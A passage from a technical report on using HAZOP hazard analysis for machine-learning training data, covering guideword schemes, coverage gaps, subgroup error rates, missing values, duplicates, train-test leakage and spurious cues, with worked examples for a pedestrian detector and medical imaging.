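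SCSC chose the cases arbitrarily, so these counts do not measure how often each property matters in practice. The cases involve operational data, such as charts, aircraft weights and medical records, and none resulted from how a model was trained. They support the view that data faults can kill people, but they cannot show which of the 23 properties matter most for training data.

### What a HAZOP team missed in 2020

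In 2020, the facilitator of a HAZOP that used the Club's guidewords realised that the team had overlooked some ways the system could fail, including overload. SCSC illustrates the danger with a high-speed data bus, a shared communication line, that connected several safety-critical systems. A faulty transceiver filled the bus with random noise. The receivers checked every message for errors, but the designers had expected errors only occasionally. With so much noise, several random messages a second passed the checks as valid, and the resulting behaviour could have been lethal.

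A 16-bit error check accepts about one in 65,536 (2¹⁶) random messages. That is ample protection against an occasional corrupted message, but if a bus carries 200,000 random messages a second, about three pass the check every second.

The team had also not considered what happens when a system correctly rejects bad data for a long time. Discarding one faulty reading is harmless if a good one follows at once, but a system that discards every reading for ten minutes is operating without information.

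SCSC uses this story to explain the Goldilocks property, and the pair "too much" and "Goldilocks" would now prompt a team to ask about overload. Prolonged rejection is still easy to miss, because "loss of availability" could mean a second or an hour and no guideword covers how long a deviation lasts. Training data can have the same problem. If a preprocessing filter discards images that are too dark to use, each rejection may be reasonable, but after several months the filter could have removed most of the night scenes.

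The evidence is a footnote about one study, with no details of the system or the team, but it is useful because it records what a team missed while using one of these lists. Guiochet warns that a list of guidewords can be too long as well as too short, and that success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together.

### HILLS and the underwater vehicle

In HILLS, a hierarchical HAZOP-like method for learning-enabled systems, Qi and colleagues divide a system into three levels and carry out a HAZOP on each. The top level is the whole vehicle, with its hardware, user and data transmission. The middle level is the model's lifecycle, with nodes for data collection, labelling, preprocessing and later steps such as deployment. The lowest level covers the parts inside the model, such as the layers that extract features from an image.

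The table gives the guidewords they redefine or add for the model and its lifecycle, with invented examples for the pedestrian detector.

| Guideword | Meaning in HILLS | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling rules do not mention umbrellas |
| Less | A smaller amount of data | Too few images show pedestrians at night |
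| More | A large amount of data | Thousands of frames show the same red light |
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | An adult has the label "child" |
| Invalid | Invalid value or data flow, possibly in conflict with other components | A box extends beyond the edge of the image |
| Incomplete | Incomplete data value | A box has a position but no height |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | Someone has deleted boxes so that the detector learns to ignore certain people |
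| Incapable | Some of the data cannot be labelled | A dark shape is too blurred to identify |

Qi and colleagues explain that in a chemical plant, "more" means "too much" water or additive. The new definition for data is only "a large amount", which is not a deviation unless the design intent sets a limit.

Their published worksheet is an extract from a longer one. These are its entries for the three data nodes, slightly reworded.

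| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | The input data is contaminated | Detect it from the data's origin |
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Users make labelling mistakes | Check the labels; keep accuracy on critical objects above X |
| Labelling | Incapable label | Low prediction accuracy | The data is incomplete | Check the labels; keep accuracy on critical objects above X |
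| Preprocessing | Part of data washing | Incorrect data ranges | Data washing is incomplete | Check consistency, such as value ranges |

In the entry for "data washing", which means cleaning the data, the cause only repeats the deviation. "Part of data washing" is said to happen because "data washing is incomplete", which gives the team nothing to fix. A real study should avoid this by naming a cause that points to a remedy, as the refinery worksheet does when it explains "too little oil circulates" with "the pump fails". For data washing, a useful cause might be that the cleaning script stops when it reaches a corrupt file and skips the rest of the folder.

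The two labelling entries have different causes but the same mitigations. Better training might help a careless annotator, but it would not help anyone label a shape too blurred to identify. If the image is blurred, the team could take a clearer picture or allow annotators to mark the region as uncertain. The threshold for "critical objects" is a good idea because it directs attention to the errors that affect safety, but the worksheet does not give a value for X or define which objects are critical.

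The extract uses neither "less" nor "more", although Qi and colleagues redefined both specifically for data. The only deviation at the collection node is a deliberate attack. "Less" would prompt analysts to ask whether the training images include enough murky water, which is an obvious question for a vehicle that finds its dock by camera. The full worksheet may include this question.

The guidewords also vary within the study. The worksheet records a "perturbed dataset" as "attacked", and an entry for the inside of the model uses "imprecise", which is on neither list of guidewords. HILLS connects deviations at different levels through shared guidewords, as well as a Bayesian network. For example, "no action" by the vehicle might be related to "no localisation" in the model's lifecycle. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guidewords is subjective and that linking levels by guideword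 works only when experts use identical words.

### Three guidewords for driving datasets

Abbaspour and colleagues apply HAZOP to datasets developed under ISO/PAS 8800, using only the guidewords "no", "less" and "wrong". Their one example is the shortage of night-time pedestrians described earlier. They consider HAZOP systematic and good at finding a broad range of hazards, but labour-intensive and qualitative.

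They do not combine these guidewords with the specification's nine dataset properties, but a team could easily do so and would get 27 pairs. Many of these make sense. "Less completeness" could mean too few night scenes, and "less independence" could mean that frames from the same video are in both the training set and the test set. Others, such as "wrong independence", have no clear meaning. The list also lacks "more", so it does not prompt a team to look for an excess, such as 9,000 nearly identical frames from a car waiting at a junction.

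To apply "less" to an existing dataset, a team also needs to know what the dataset contains. Abbaspour and colleagues checked what the publishers of several public driving datasets document about each property. For three widely used datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. They found only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because the publications lacked details such as measured labelling error rates and coverage targets. They found partial evidence of independence for KITTI and none for the other two. A team that starts from public data may therefore have to measure these properties itself before it can identify deviations.

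### The pairs side by side

The next table lists possible faults in the pedestrian data and the closest pairs from each scheme. The last column combines "no", "less" and "wrong" with the ISO/PAS 8800 properties. A dash means no pair clearly fits. Many of the matches are a matter of judgement.

| Fault in the pedestrian data | Data Safety Guidance 3.7 | HILLS | ISO/PAS 8800 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
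| Too few pedestrians at night | Insufficient completeness; Goldilocks, too little; partial loss of fidelity | Less data | Less completeness; less representativeness |
| Thousands of near-identical frames | Goldilocks, too much | More data | — |
| An adult labelled "child" | Incorrect integrity | Wrong label | Less accuracy |
| A pedestrian without a box | Partial loss of completeness | Incomplete label | Less completeness |
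| Images older than the limit | Loss of timeliness; lifetime, too late | — | Less temporality |
| The same video in training and test sets | Incorrect usage | — | Less independence |
| Images altered by an attacker | Loss of integrity | Perturbed data | Less integrity |
| Annotators treat umbrellas differently | Loss of consistency | Part of definition | — |
| A cue that predicts pedestrians only in the training data | — | — | — |

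The Club's list covers the most faults, but many of its pairs have little to do with what a model learns. Twelve of the 23 properties, accounting for 66 pairs, can directly affect what a model learns: integrity, completeness, consistency, format, accuracy, resolution, timeliness, fidelity, lifetime, Goldilocks, suppression, and intended destination or usage. Suppression is easy to overlook, but it matters because a model will learn again from images withdrawn for bad labels if they return to the training set.

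Another eight properties, with 51 pairs, mainly concern whether people can find, check, understand or control the data. They are traceability, verifiability, availability, accessibility, history, disposability, analysability and explainability. If a team loses the record of where an image came from, a fault becomes harder to trace and correct, so the loss may deserve an action even though it changes neither the image nor the weights of a model trained on it.

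Continuity, priority and sequencing account for the remaining 15 pairs. They matter for live messages and for a model that follows people through a video, but much less for a detector that examines each image separately. This sorting is rough and would change for a different system, but it can save a lot of work. With five nodes (collection, labelling, preprocessing, augmentation and splitting), using 66 pairs instead of 132 reduces the number of questions from 660 to 330.

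Some of the remaining pairs overlap. A shortage of night-time pedestrians fits three of the Club's pairs, so a team could record it three times, or not at all if each person expects someone else to do it. A rule such as recording every shortage under completeness would prevent this. A few overlaps are worth keeping. "Loss of timeliness" and "lifetime, too late" both describe old images, but the second also prompts the team to set an expiry date.

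The list also reflects its origin in operational data. In an appendix on machine learning, SCSC discusses coverage, diversity, bias and data shared between the training and validation sets, but the list has no separate property for any of them. The appendix suggests that developers consider all the existing properties. Coverage then falls under "completeness" along with missing values, which creates the ambiguity described in the previous section. Shared data has to go under "intended destination or usage", which SCSC defines by who should have access to the data. A test image that ends up in the training set fits that definition only if the team treats the training process as a recipient.

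### Proportions, ambiguous labels and spurious cues

A proportion can change without anyone removing data. Suppose 5,000 of a dataset's 20,000 pedestrians appear at night, which meets the design intent of at least a quarter. The team then adds 20,000 daytime pedestrians. The night-time share falls to 12.5%, although all 5,000 night-time pedestrians are still there and every new image is good. An analyst applying "less" will find this deviation only if the parameter is the share of night-time pedestrians rather than their number.

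None of the schemes lists proportion as a parameter. "Less representativeness" comes close, but it compares the data with conditions on the road, and the design intent may call for different proportions. The Goldilocks property covers the amount of data but not the mixture. SCSC does warn, in its appendix on machine learning, that adding artificial examples of rare events can impair a system's performance in ordinary conditions. Teams can easily fill this gap by adding "proportion" as a parameter for each group that matters and applying "more" and "less" to it.

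Ambiguous labels are harder to match to a guideword because "wrong" and "incorrect" assume that a right answer exists. The person astride a bicycle from the earlier example may be clearly visible, and "pedestrian" and "cyclist" may both be reasonable labels. "Incapable" does not fit, since an annotator can label the person without difficulty. "Part of" is the best prompt if the team applies it to the written labelling rules, because "part of the labelling rules" leads the team to ask which cases the rules leave out. "Loss of consistency" can also reveal the ambiguity, but only if at least two annotators have labelled similar cases and someone compares their work.

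A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once the model is in use. Suppose the team needs more night scenes and films its own staff, who wear reflective vests for safety. The dataset now has enough pedestrians at night, and every box is correct. The detector may still learn to find vests in the dark and miss people in ordinary coats.

The fault is in the association between two features, but a guideword normally applies to one parameter at a time. A team could make each association a parameter and ask whether it is stronger than intended. With 20 recorded features, that gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 associations to examine, not counting combinations of three or more. If nobody recorded what the pedestrians were wearing, none of these associations would include the vest.

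The most promising prompt is "as well as", one of the basic guidewords in the IEC standard, because it leads a team to ask what else is present whenever a pedestrian is. None of the three schemes adapts it to data. The Club's list includes "spurious", but only with the Goldilocks property, where it refers to unwanted data. For a related problem, a model that mistakes shadows for obstacles, Abbaspour and colleagues use error guessing, in which engineers list likely failures from experience, then find or create images to test for them. This works for shadows because engineers already know that shadows confuse cameras, but someone would have to suspect the vests before testing for them.

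## What happens when cases are missing or appear in the wrong proportions?

For coverage, "no" means the dataset has no examples of a condition the specification requires, such as wheelchair users, and "less" means it has too few. "Part of" describes missing combinations of conditions, such as children at night. For representativeness or balance, "less" means a group's share of the dataset is too small. The gaps discussed here are accidental, unlike those a developer creates deliberately by, for example, removing dangerous material from a chatbot's training data.

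### The chance of missing a condition

If a condition affects a fraction p of pedestrians, a randomly chosen pedestrian lacks it with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n pedestrians in an independent random sample lack it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a condition affects one pedestrian in 5,000, a dataset of 10,000 pedestrians should contain two examples on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 13.5%. A dataset needs about 15,000 pedestrians to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example. One example is of little use for training or testing. With 10,000 pedestrians, the chance of getting fewer than five examples is about 95%.

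The formula assumes that samples are independent, but video frames from the same drive are not. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians come from 100 drives, and the condition is a kind of weather that lasts a whole drive and affects one drive in 5,000. The team then has 100 chances to record it, not 10,000, and the probability of missing it is 98%. A data specification should therefore set a minimum number of separate drives or places as well as a minimum number of images.

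### Why an average hides a small group

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images after labelling the pedestrians by age and gender. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children, so the overall miss rate works out at 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults. The overall rate would have been only 26.0% if the detectors had missed every child.

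Some gaps appear only when conditions are combined. The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men. The miss rate for children rose from 41.25% by day to 63.20% at night, though the night figure is imprecise because the dataset made up entirely of night scenes contained only 68 labelled children. Li and colleagues could not test fog or snow because the datasets contained too few such images.

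A group is even harder to study when the dataset has no label for it. *PMMA* (2026) notes that widely used driving datasets do not distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. Researchers therefore cannot use these datasets to measure how often a detector misses wheelchair users.

### Error rates by group in face analysis

The best-known measurements of this kind come from software that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined their skin types. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the photographs through commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, with these error rates:

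| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

As in the earlier day and night example, the overall error rate depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, an existing US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With those proportions, IBM's overall error would fall from 12.1% to about 5.1%, even if its error rate for each group stayed the same.

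Differences in photo quality between countries do not fully explain the results. The South African photographs had consistent lighting and poses, yet Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and no one else. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is a plausible cause, but the test could not confirm it because the companies did not disclose that data.

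When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's classifier, which was not in the first test, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group.

NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition software, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives under-representation in training data as one possible cause of false matches between different people. Missed matches depend more on photo quality, such as under-exposure of dark skin. A HAZOP worksheet should list these causes separately, because collecting more training images of a group will not fix a passport-control camera that under-exposes their faces.

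The differences persist in recent software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports large gains in accuracy over the past decade but lists children among the remaining sources of error. One algorithm's false-match rate for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Gender Shades measured groups that the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) looked for groups that the labels did not record. They use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subgroups within a class that can affect how well a model performs.

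A clear example is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

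About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The drain is also a spurious cue, which the next section covers, but an analyst could have found the same problem by applying the guideword "less" to the number of untreated patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. An expert can list subgroups in advance and label them in the test data, but will miss any not on the list. Someone can look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Software can also group images by the model's internal features and compare error rates between the groups. For pneumothorax, this produced a high-error group in which 17% of images showed a drain and a low-error group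 in which 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subgroups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason grouping cases by a network's features can fail. Training tends to make a network less sensitive to variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a hospital takes its X-rays. If those differences cause errors but barely affect the network's features, grouping by features will not reveal them. Hospital records often omit such details, so they may not help either.

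### Rare cases and difficult cases

Models can do worse on common cases than on rare ones, so a team can't rely on case counts to find weaknesses. In the bone and joint X-rays, images showing surgical hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

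Pedestrian detection has similar exceptions. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. About three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them an average of 4.9 percentage points more often than people with bent elbows. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, although the two views were about equally common. A side view often means that someone is crossing the road, so these misses matter for emergency braking. These proportions describe the test images; the detectors were trained on other datasets, where the proportions may differ.

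Size is another possible explanation for the results on children. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. If size is the main cause, a sharper camera might help more than extra images of children. Size does not explain the differences between poses, which remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests on larger pedestrians only.

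Rarity is still a partial guide to where a model makes large errors. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) compares rare episodes with "hard" ones, on which a navigation model made large errors. Hard episodes made up 4.92% of the whole set but 14.48% of the rare episodes, so rare episodes were about three times as likely as average to be hard. But only 24.18% of the hard episodes were rare, so a team that searched only rare cases would have missed about three-quarters of the hard ones. In a worksheet, a count is enough to record the deviation "less", but the consequence column needs an error rate for that group.

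### How proportions distort a score

The proportions of the classes also affect how to interpret a model's output. Suppose the last stage of the pedestrian detector gives each image patch a score for the probability that it shows a pedestrian. The score is calibrated on the training data if, for example, 90% of the patches that score 0.9 show one. The developer balanced that data so that half of the patches show pedestrians, but only 1% of patches do on the road.

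Suppose that in a balanced sample of 1,000 patches with pedestrians and 1,000 without, 90 of those with pedestrians and 10 of those without score 0.9. Of the 100 patches with that score, 90 show a pedestrian, so the score matches the probability. On the road, there are 99,000 patches without pedestrians for every 1,000 with them. At the same rates, 90 patches with pedestrians and 990 without score 0.9. Only 90 of those 1,080 patches show a pedestrian, so a score of 0.9 now means a probability of about 0.08.

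The general correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. If s is the original score, π the share of pedestrians in training and π′ their share in use, the corrected score s′ satisfies:

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Here the odds fall from 9 to 9 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.091, which again gives a probability of 0.083. If the car braked for every patch with an uncorrected score of 0.9, it would brake wrongly eleven times out of twelve. A patch would need an uncorrected score of about 0.9989 to have a 90% chance of showing a pedestrian. The problem doesn't show up in AUC, because the correction leaves the patches in the same order.

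The correction is valid only if nothing changes except the proportions. Pedestrians must look the same in training and in use, and so must everything else. The developer also has to know π′, which differs between a motorway and a school street and may change over time.

*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a system from the dashcam company Nexar that predicts collisions from video. About 88% of its source data contained no collision, but the developers trained it on two clips without a collision for every clip with one. Collisions are far rarer in ordinary driving, so anyone who read the system's raw score as the probability of a collision would greatly overestimate the danger.

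### Missing values

A record can also have an empty field. A team's options then depend on why the value is missing. If a fault deletes weather tags from randomly chosen images, the tags are missing completely at random, and those that remain are a smaller but fair sample.

Statisticians call tags "missing at random" if they are missing more often at night, but equally often in rain and dry weather on any given night. The name is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern, though it depends only on something the team has recorded. The team can calculate the share of rain separately for day and night, then average the two, weighted by the number of images in each.

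Values are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Li and colleagues' weather labels may be an example. Of 5,933 images, the annotators labelled 277 as rainy and 3,800 as not rainy, but could not judge the other 1,856. Drizzle is probably harder to judge than bright sunshine or a downpour, so rain may well be more common in the unlabelled images than in the labelled ones. The rainy share is 6.8% among the labelled images, but it could be anything from 4.7% to 36.0% among all 5,933, depending on how many of the unlabelled images show rain.

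The team can't narrow that range from the labels alone without assuming something about the missing ones. It needs outside information, such as weather-station records for the time and place of each image. Filling in the missing labels as "not rainy" by default would only hide the uncertainty.

Quality filters can also remove whole records selectively. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) reports evidence that a filter for images of people in construction robotics selectively rejected one group of poses. The pose labels used for the audit contained errors, which made a simple count of rejected poses unreliable, so the conclusion rests on other measurements. A team that audits its own filter should therefore check a sample of rejected images by eye.

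### Collecting the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to collect more of what is missing. Abbaspour and colleagues treat this as a planning problem in which a team chooses drives that fill the most gaps for the fewest kilometres. Nexar's developers ran their earlier model over millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips it rated as risky to human annotators. They also searched an index of recordings for under-represented conditions, such as animals, snow and junctions at night.

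The labelled dataset grew from 40,000 videos to 178,500. For collisions involving animals, the model flagged 78.9% of events in advance, up from 66.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 7.4% to 3.7%. The developers changed the training procedure at the same time, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. The number of videos with positive labels rose only from 20,000 to 24,100, which shows how scarce such events are even in a very large archive. Animals remained the most difficult group.

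When a team uses an existing model to choose new data, clips showing a type of danger the model does not recognise get a low score and nobody reviews them. Searching for clips by condition avoids this, but only for conditions that someone thinks to search for.

Adding data without a target can also leave too few rare cases. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged more than a dozen driving datasets and still had too few rare scenes, such as those with police officers or geese. However, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) argues that useful data often exists in little-known datasets. In a preliminary test, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 made reasoning errors on scenes from Northern Europe and India. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) notes that some events, such as accidents and near misses, are too dangerous to wait for or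 to stage.

### Reweighting and synthetic data

Reweighting changes how much each existing example influences training. Each example in a group gets a weight equal to the group's target share divided by its actual share, and training multiplies the penalty for errors on that example by the weight. If children at night make up 0.2% of the pedestrians in the data and the target is 5%, each of those examples gets a weight of 25.

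Weighting cannot fix the deviation "no", because there are no examples to weight. It also does little for a very small group. Counting twenty children 25 times each adds no new coats or streets, and a mistake in one of their labels counts 25 times too. If a large network already fits all twenty almost perfectly, their penalties are close to zero, and multiplying them by 25 has little effect. Reweighting one class against another also distorts the scores, as balancing does, so the scores need the same correction.

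The team also needs to know which examples belong to the group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging, where the records that define a group are often incomplete. Some methods reduce the need for group labels by giving more weight to examples that are difficult for the model, but these examples can include mislabelled images as well as images from neglected groups.

A change that helps one group may harm another. *CIFA* (2026) proposes auditing face-analysis models on subgroups defined by both demographic group and visual context, then repeating the audit on the same subgroups after any correction. For the pedestrian detector, a team that reweighted examples of children at night would also measure the miss rates for adults at night and children by day.

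Synthetic data can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film. Abbaspour and colleagues cite Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. But a simulator can produce only what its designers included. If all the children at night are computer-generated, the detector may learn to recognise the graphics instead of the children. Testing on real images would reveal this, but teams usually use synthetic data because they have few real images. With only 20 real children in the test, a team could miss a serious failure because of the uncertainty of about 11 percentage points calculated earlier.

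### Can a list of conditions ever be complete?

These remedies work best when someone has named the missing condition. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) propose naming missing conditions systematically by using an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. They built one ontology for emergency vehicles and another for image quality, and they consider a training set complete if it has enough examples of every variation the ontologies describe.

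Like the coverage grids described earlier, the description may be incomplete. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that new treatments and diseases can make a list of medical subgroups obsolete at any time. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) argues that defining driving scenarios requires exact assumptions that nobody can justify about an open-ended world. It proposes looking instead for inputs in regions where the training data is sparse. This can flag a strange scene that nobody has named, but it will miss common scenes that are difficult for the model, like most of the hard episodes in the navigation study.

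A team can estimate how much its list leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample by the sample size. Suppose that annotators sort 10,000 independently sampled pedestrians into types by age, clothing, posture and surroundings, and that 30 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next pedestrian belongs to an unseen type is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. On a road with 100,000 pedestrians a day, that is about 300 people a day. The estimate doesn't identify these people or show whether the detector would miss them. It also depends on how finely the annotators divide the types. If they never record reflective vests, a pedestrian without one will not count as a new type.

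## What happens when the data contains too much, or unwanted extras?

A team uses the guideword "more" to look for too much of something that belongs in the data, such as extra copies of a good image, and "as well as" to look for things that do not belong there, such as test images in the training set. Extras are easy to overlook because a dataset that contains them can still meet every minimum in its specification.

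### Duplicates

A record that appears k times counts k times in training. This has the same effect as the reweighting described earlier, except that nobody chose the weight. Suppose the 9,000 near-identical frames from the car at the junction all show the same woman at the kerb, and the dataset has 20,000 pedestrian boxes. Then 45% of the boxes show her. Early in training, she has almost as much influence on the model's parameters as everyone else combined. Once the model fits her almost perfectly, the remaining copies mostly waste computing time.

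The clearest measurements come from text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four English datasets in two ways. One method finds any run of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that occurs more than once. The other compares whole documents by the five-token sequences they contain. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is the share of sequences that they have in common:

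|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Near-duplicates made up 0.39% of the training examples from Wikipedia and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. The developers of C4 and RealNews had already removed duplicates, but their methods relied on exact matches, so they missed pages that differed only in a date or a place name.

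Lee and colleagues trained one language model on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the first model's unprompted output consisted of long passages copied from its training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. Deduplication did not make the models worse overall at predicting unseen text.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a higher test loss after deduplication, which seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results. However, it scored the models on ordinary C4 text, which itself contains duplicates. Lee and colleagues also found higher error on test passages that had copies in the original training data, so the results may be compatible. Deduplication is also never complete. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that deduplication reduces memorisation but notes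 that different valid definitions of a duplicate leave different copies behind.

A specification for pedestrian images needs its own definition of a duplicate. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart differ in almost every pixel, so a search for identical files would keep both. A limit on the number of frames per person per drive would work better. The team must also exempt deliberate copies, such as repeated images of children at night.

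### Leakage between training and test data

Copies cause a different problem when they land on both sides of the train-test split. Suppose a model correctly judges whether a pedestrian is present in 90% of new images. A tenth of the test set also appears in the training set, and the model has memorised those images and gets them all right. Its measured accuracy is:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 100% = 91%

If a is the true accuracy and m is the memorised share of the test set, the measured error rate is (1 − m)(1 − a), so leakage hides a fraction m of the errors. Even when the overall effect is only one percentage point, the leakage can be concentrated in a small group. For example, if the detector misses 40% of children at night and has memorised half of the 20 in the test set, its expected miss rate for them in the test is only 20%.

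Leaking test images into the training data hides a hazard rather than creating one. The model is right 90% of the time on new images whether or not the test set leaked, and the extra training images may help it slightly. But the developer may approve a detector for use in cars when it should have failed its test. In a HAZOP worksheet, testing is an existing safeguard against many other deviations, including missing night scenes and bad labels, so a team that finds leakage should review every row that relies on the leaked test.

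Leakage can still lead to a worse model if developers use the affected scores to choose between candidates. Lee and colleagues warn that leakage favours models that memorise. When they tested Transformer-XL, an existing language model, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 10.1 on test passages with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on passages without one.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) divides leakage into eight types. The table adds an invented example of each for the pedestrian detector.

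| Type of leakage | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team reports accuracy on the training images |
| Preprocessing before the split | The team copies rare night images, then splits the data, so copies land on both sides |
| Feature selection on all the data | The team uses the test images to decide which camera channels to keep |
| Duplicates | The same photograph is in both sets under two file names |
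| Illegitimate features | A caption in the corner of the frame names the staged scene |
| Temporal leakage | The training images are newer than the test images |
| Dependence between the sets | Both sets contain frames from the same drive |
| Sampling bias in the test set | The team leaves out test images that are hard to judge |

Leakage generally only hides hazards, but illegitimate features can also create them. A detector that has learned to read captions will perform worse on the road, where there are no captions. The last type goes beyond the usual meaning of leakage, and a HAZOP team could record it as a lack of representativeness in the test set.

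Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 survey found 20 papers that reported leakage errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 studies. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), reduced the number of studies to 294. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These totals do not measure how common leakage is, because the survey started from papers that had already found errors. They are probably an undercount, since most of the reviews were based only on the published papers, not the code.

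Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Leakage can also go unnoticed for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer study in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

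Finding an overlap does not prove that it raised the score. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed the overlapping test items and compared the resulting change in accuracy with the changes from 100 random removals of the same number of items. It concluded that the overlap had no major effect. The pedestrian team could do the same with test images from streets that also appear in the training set.

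Searching for overlap also requires a rule for what counts as overlap. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the language model of the same name, treats the task as an approximate text search. The search must distinguish between documents that copy a test question and the source material behind the question.

### Spurious cues in chest X-rays

Much of the best evidence on spurious cues comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

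A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score can be higher than either because AUC compares every image that shows pneumonia with every image that does not. At the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of those pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

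A separate model identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left or right. Hiding the markers would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

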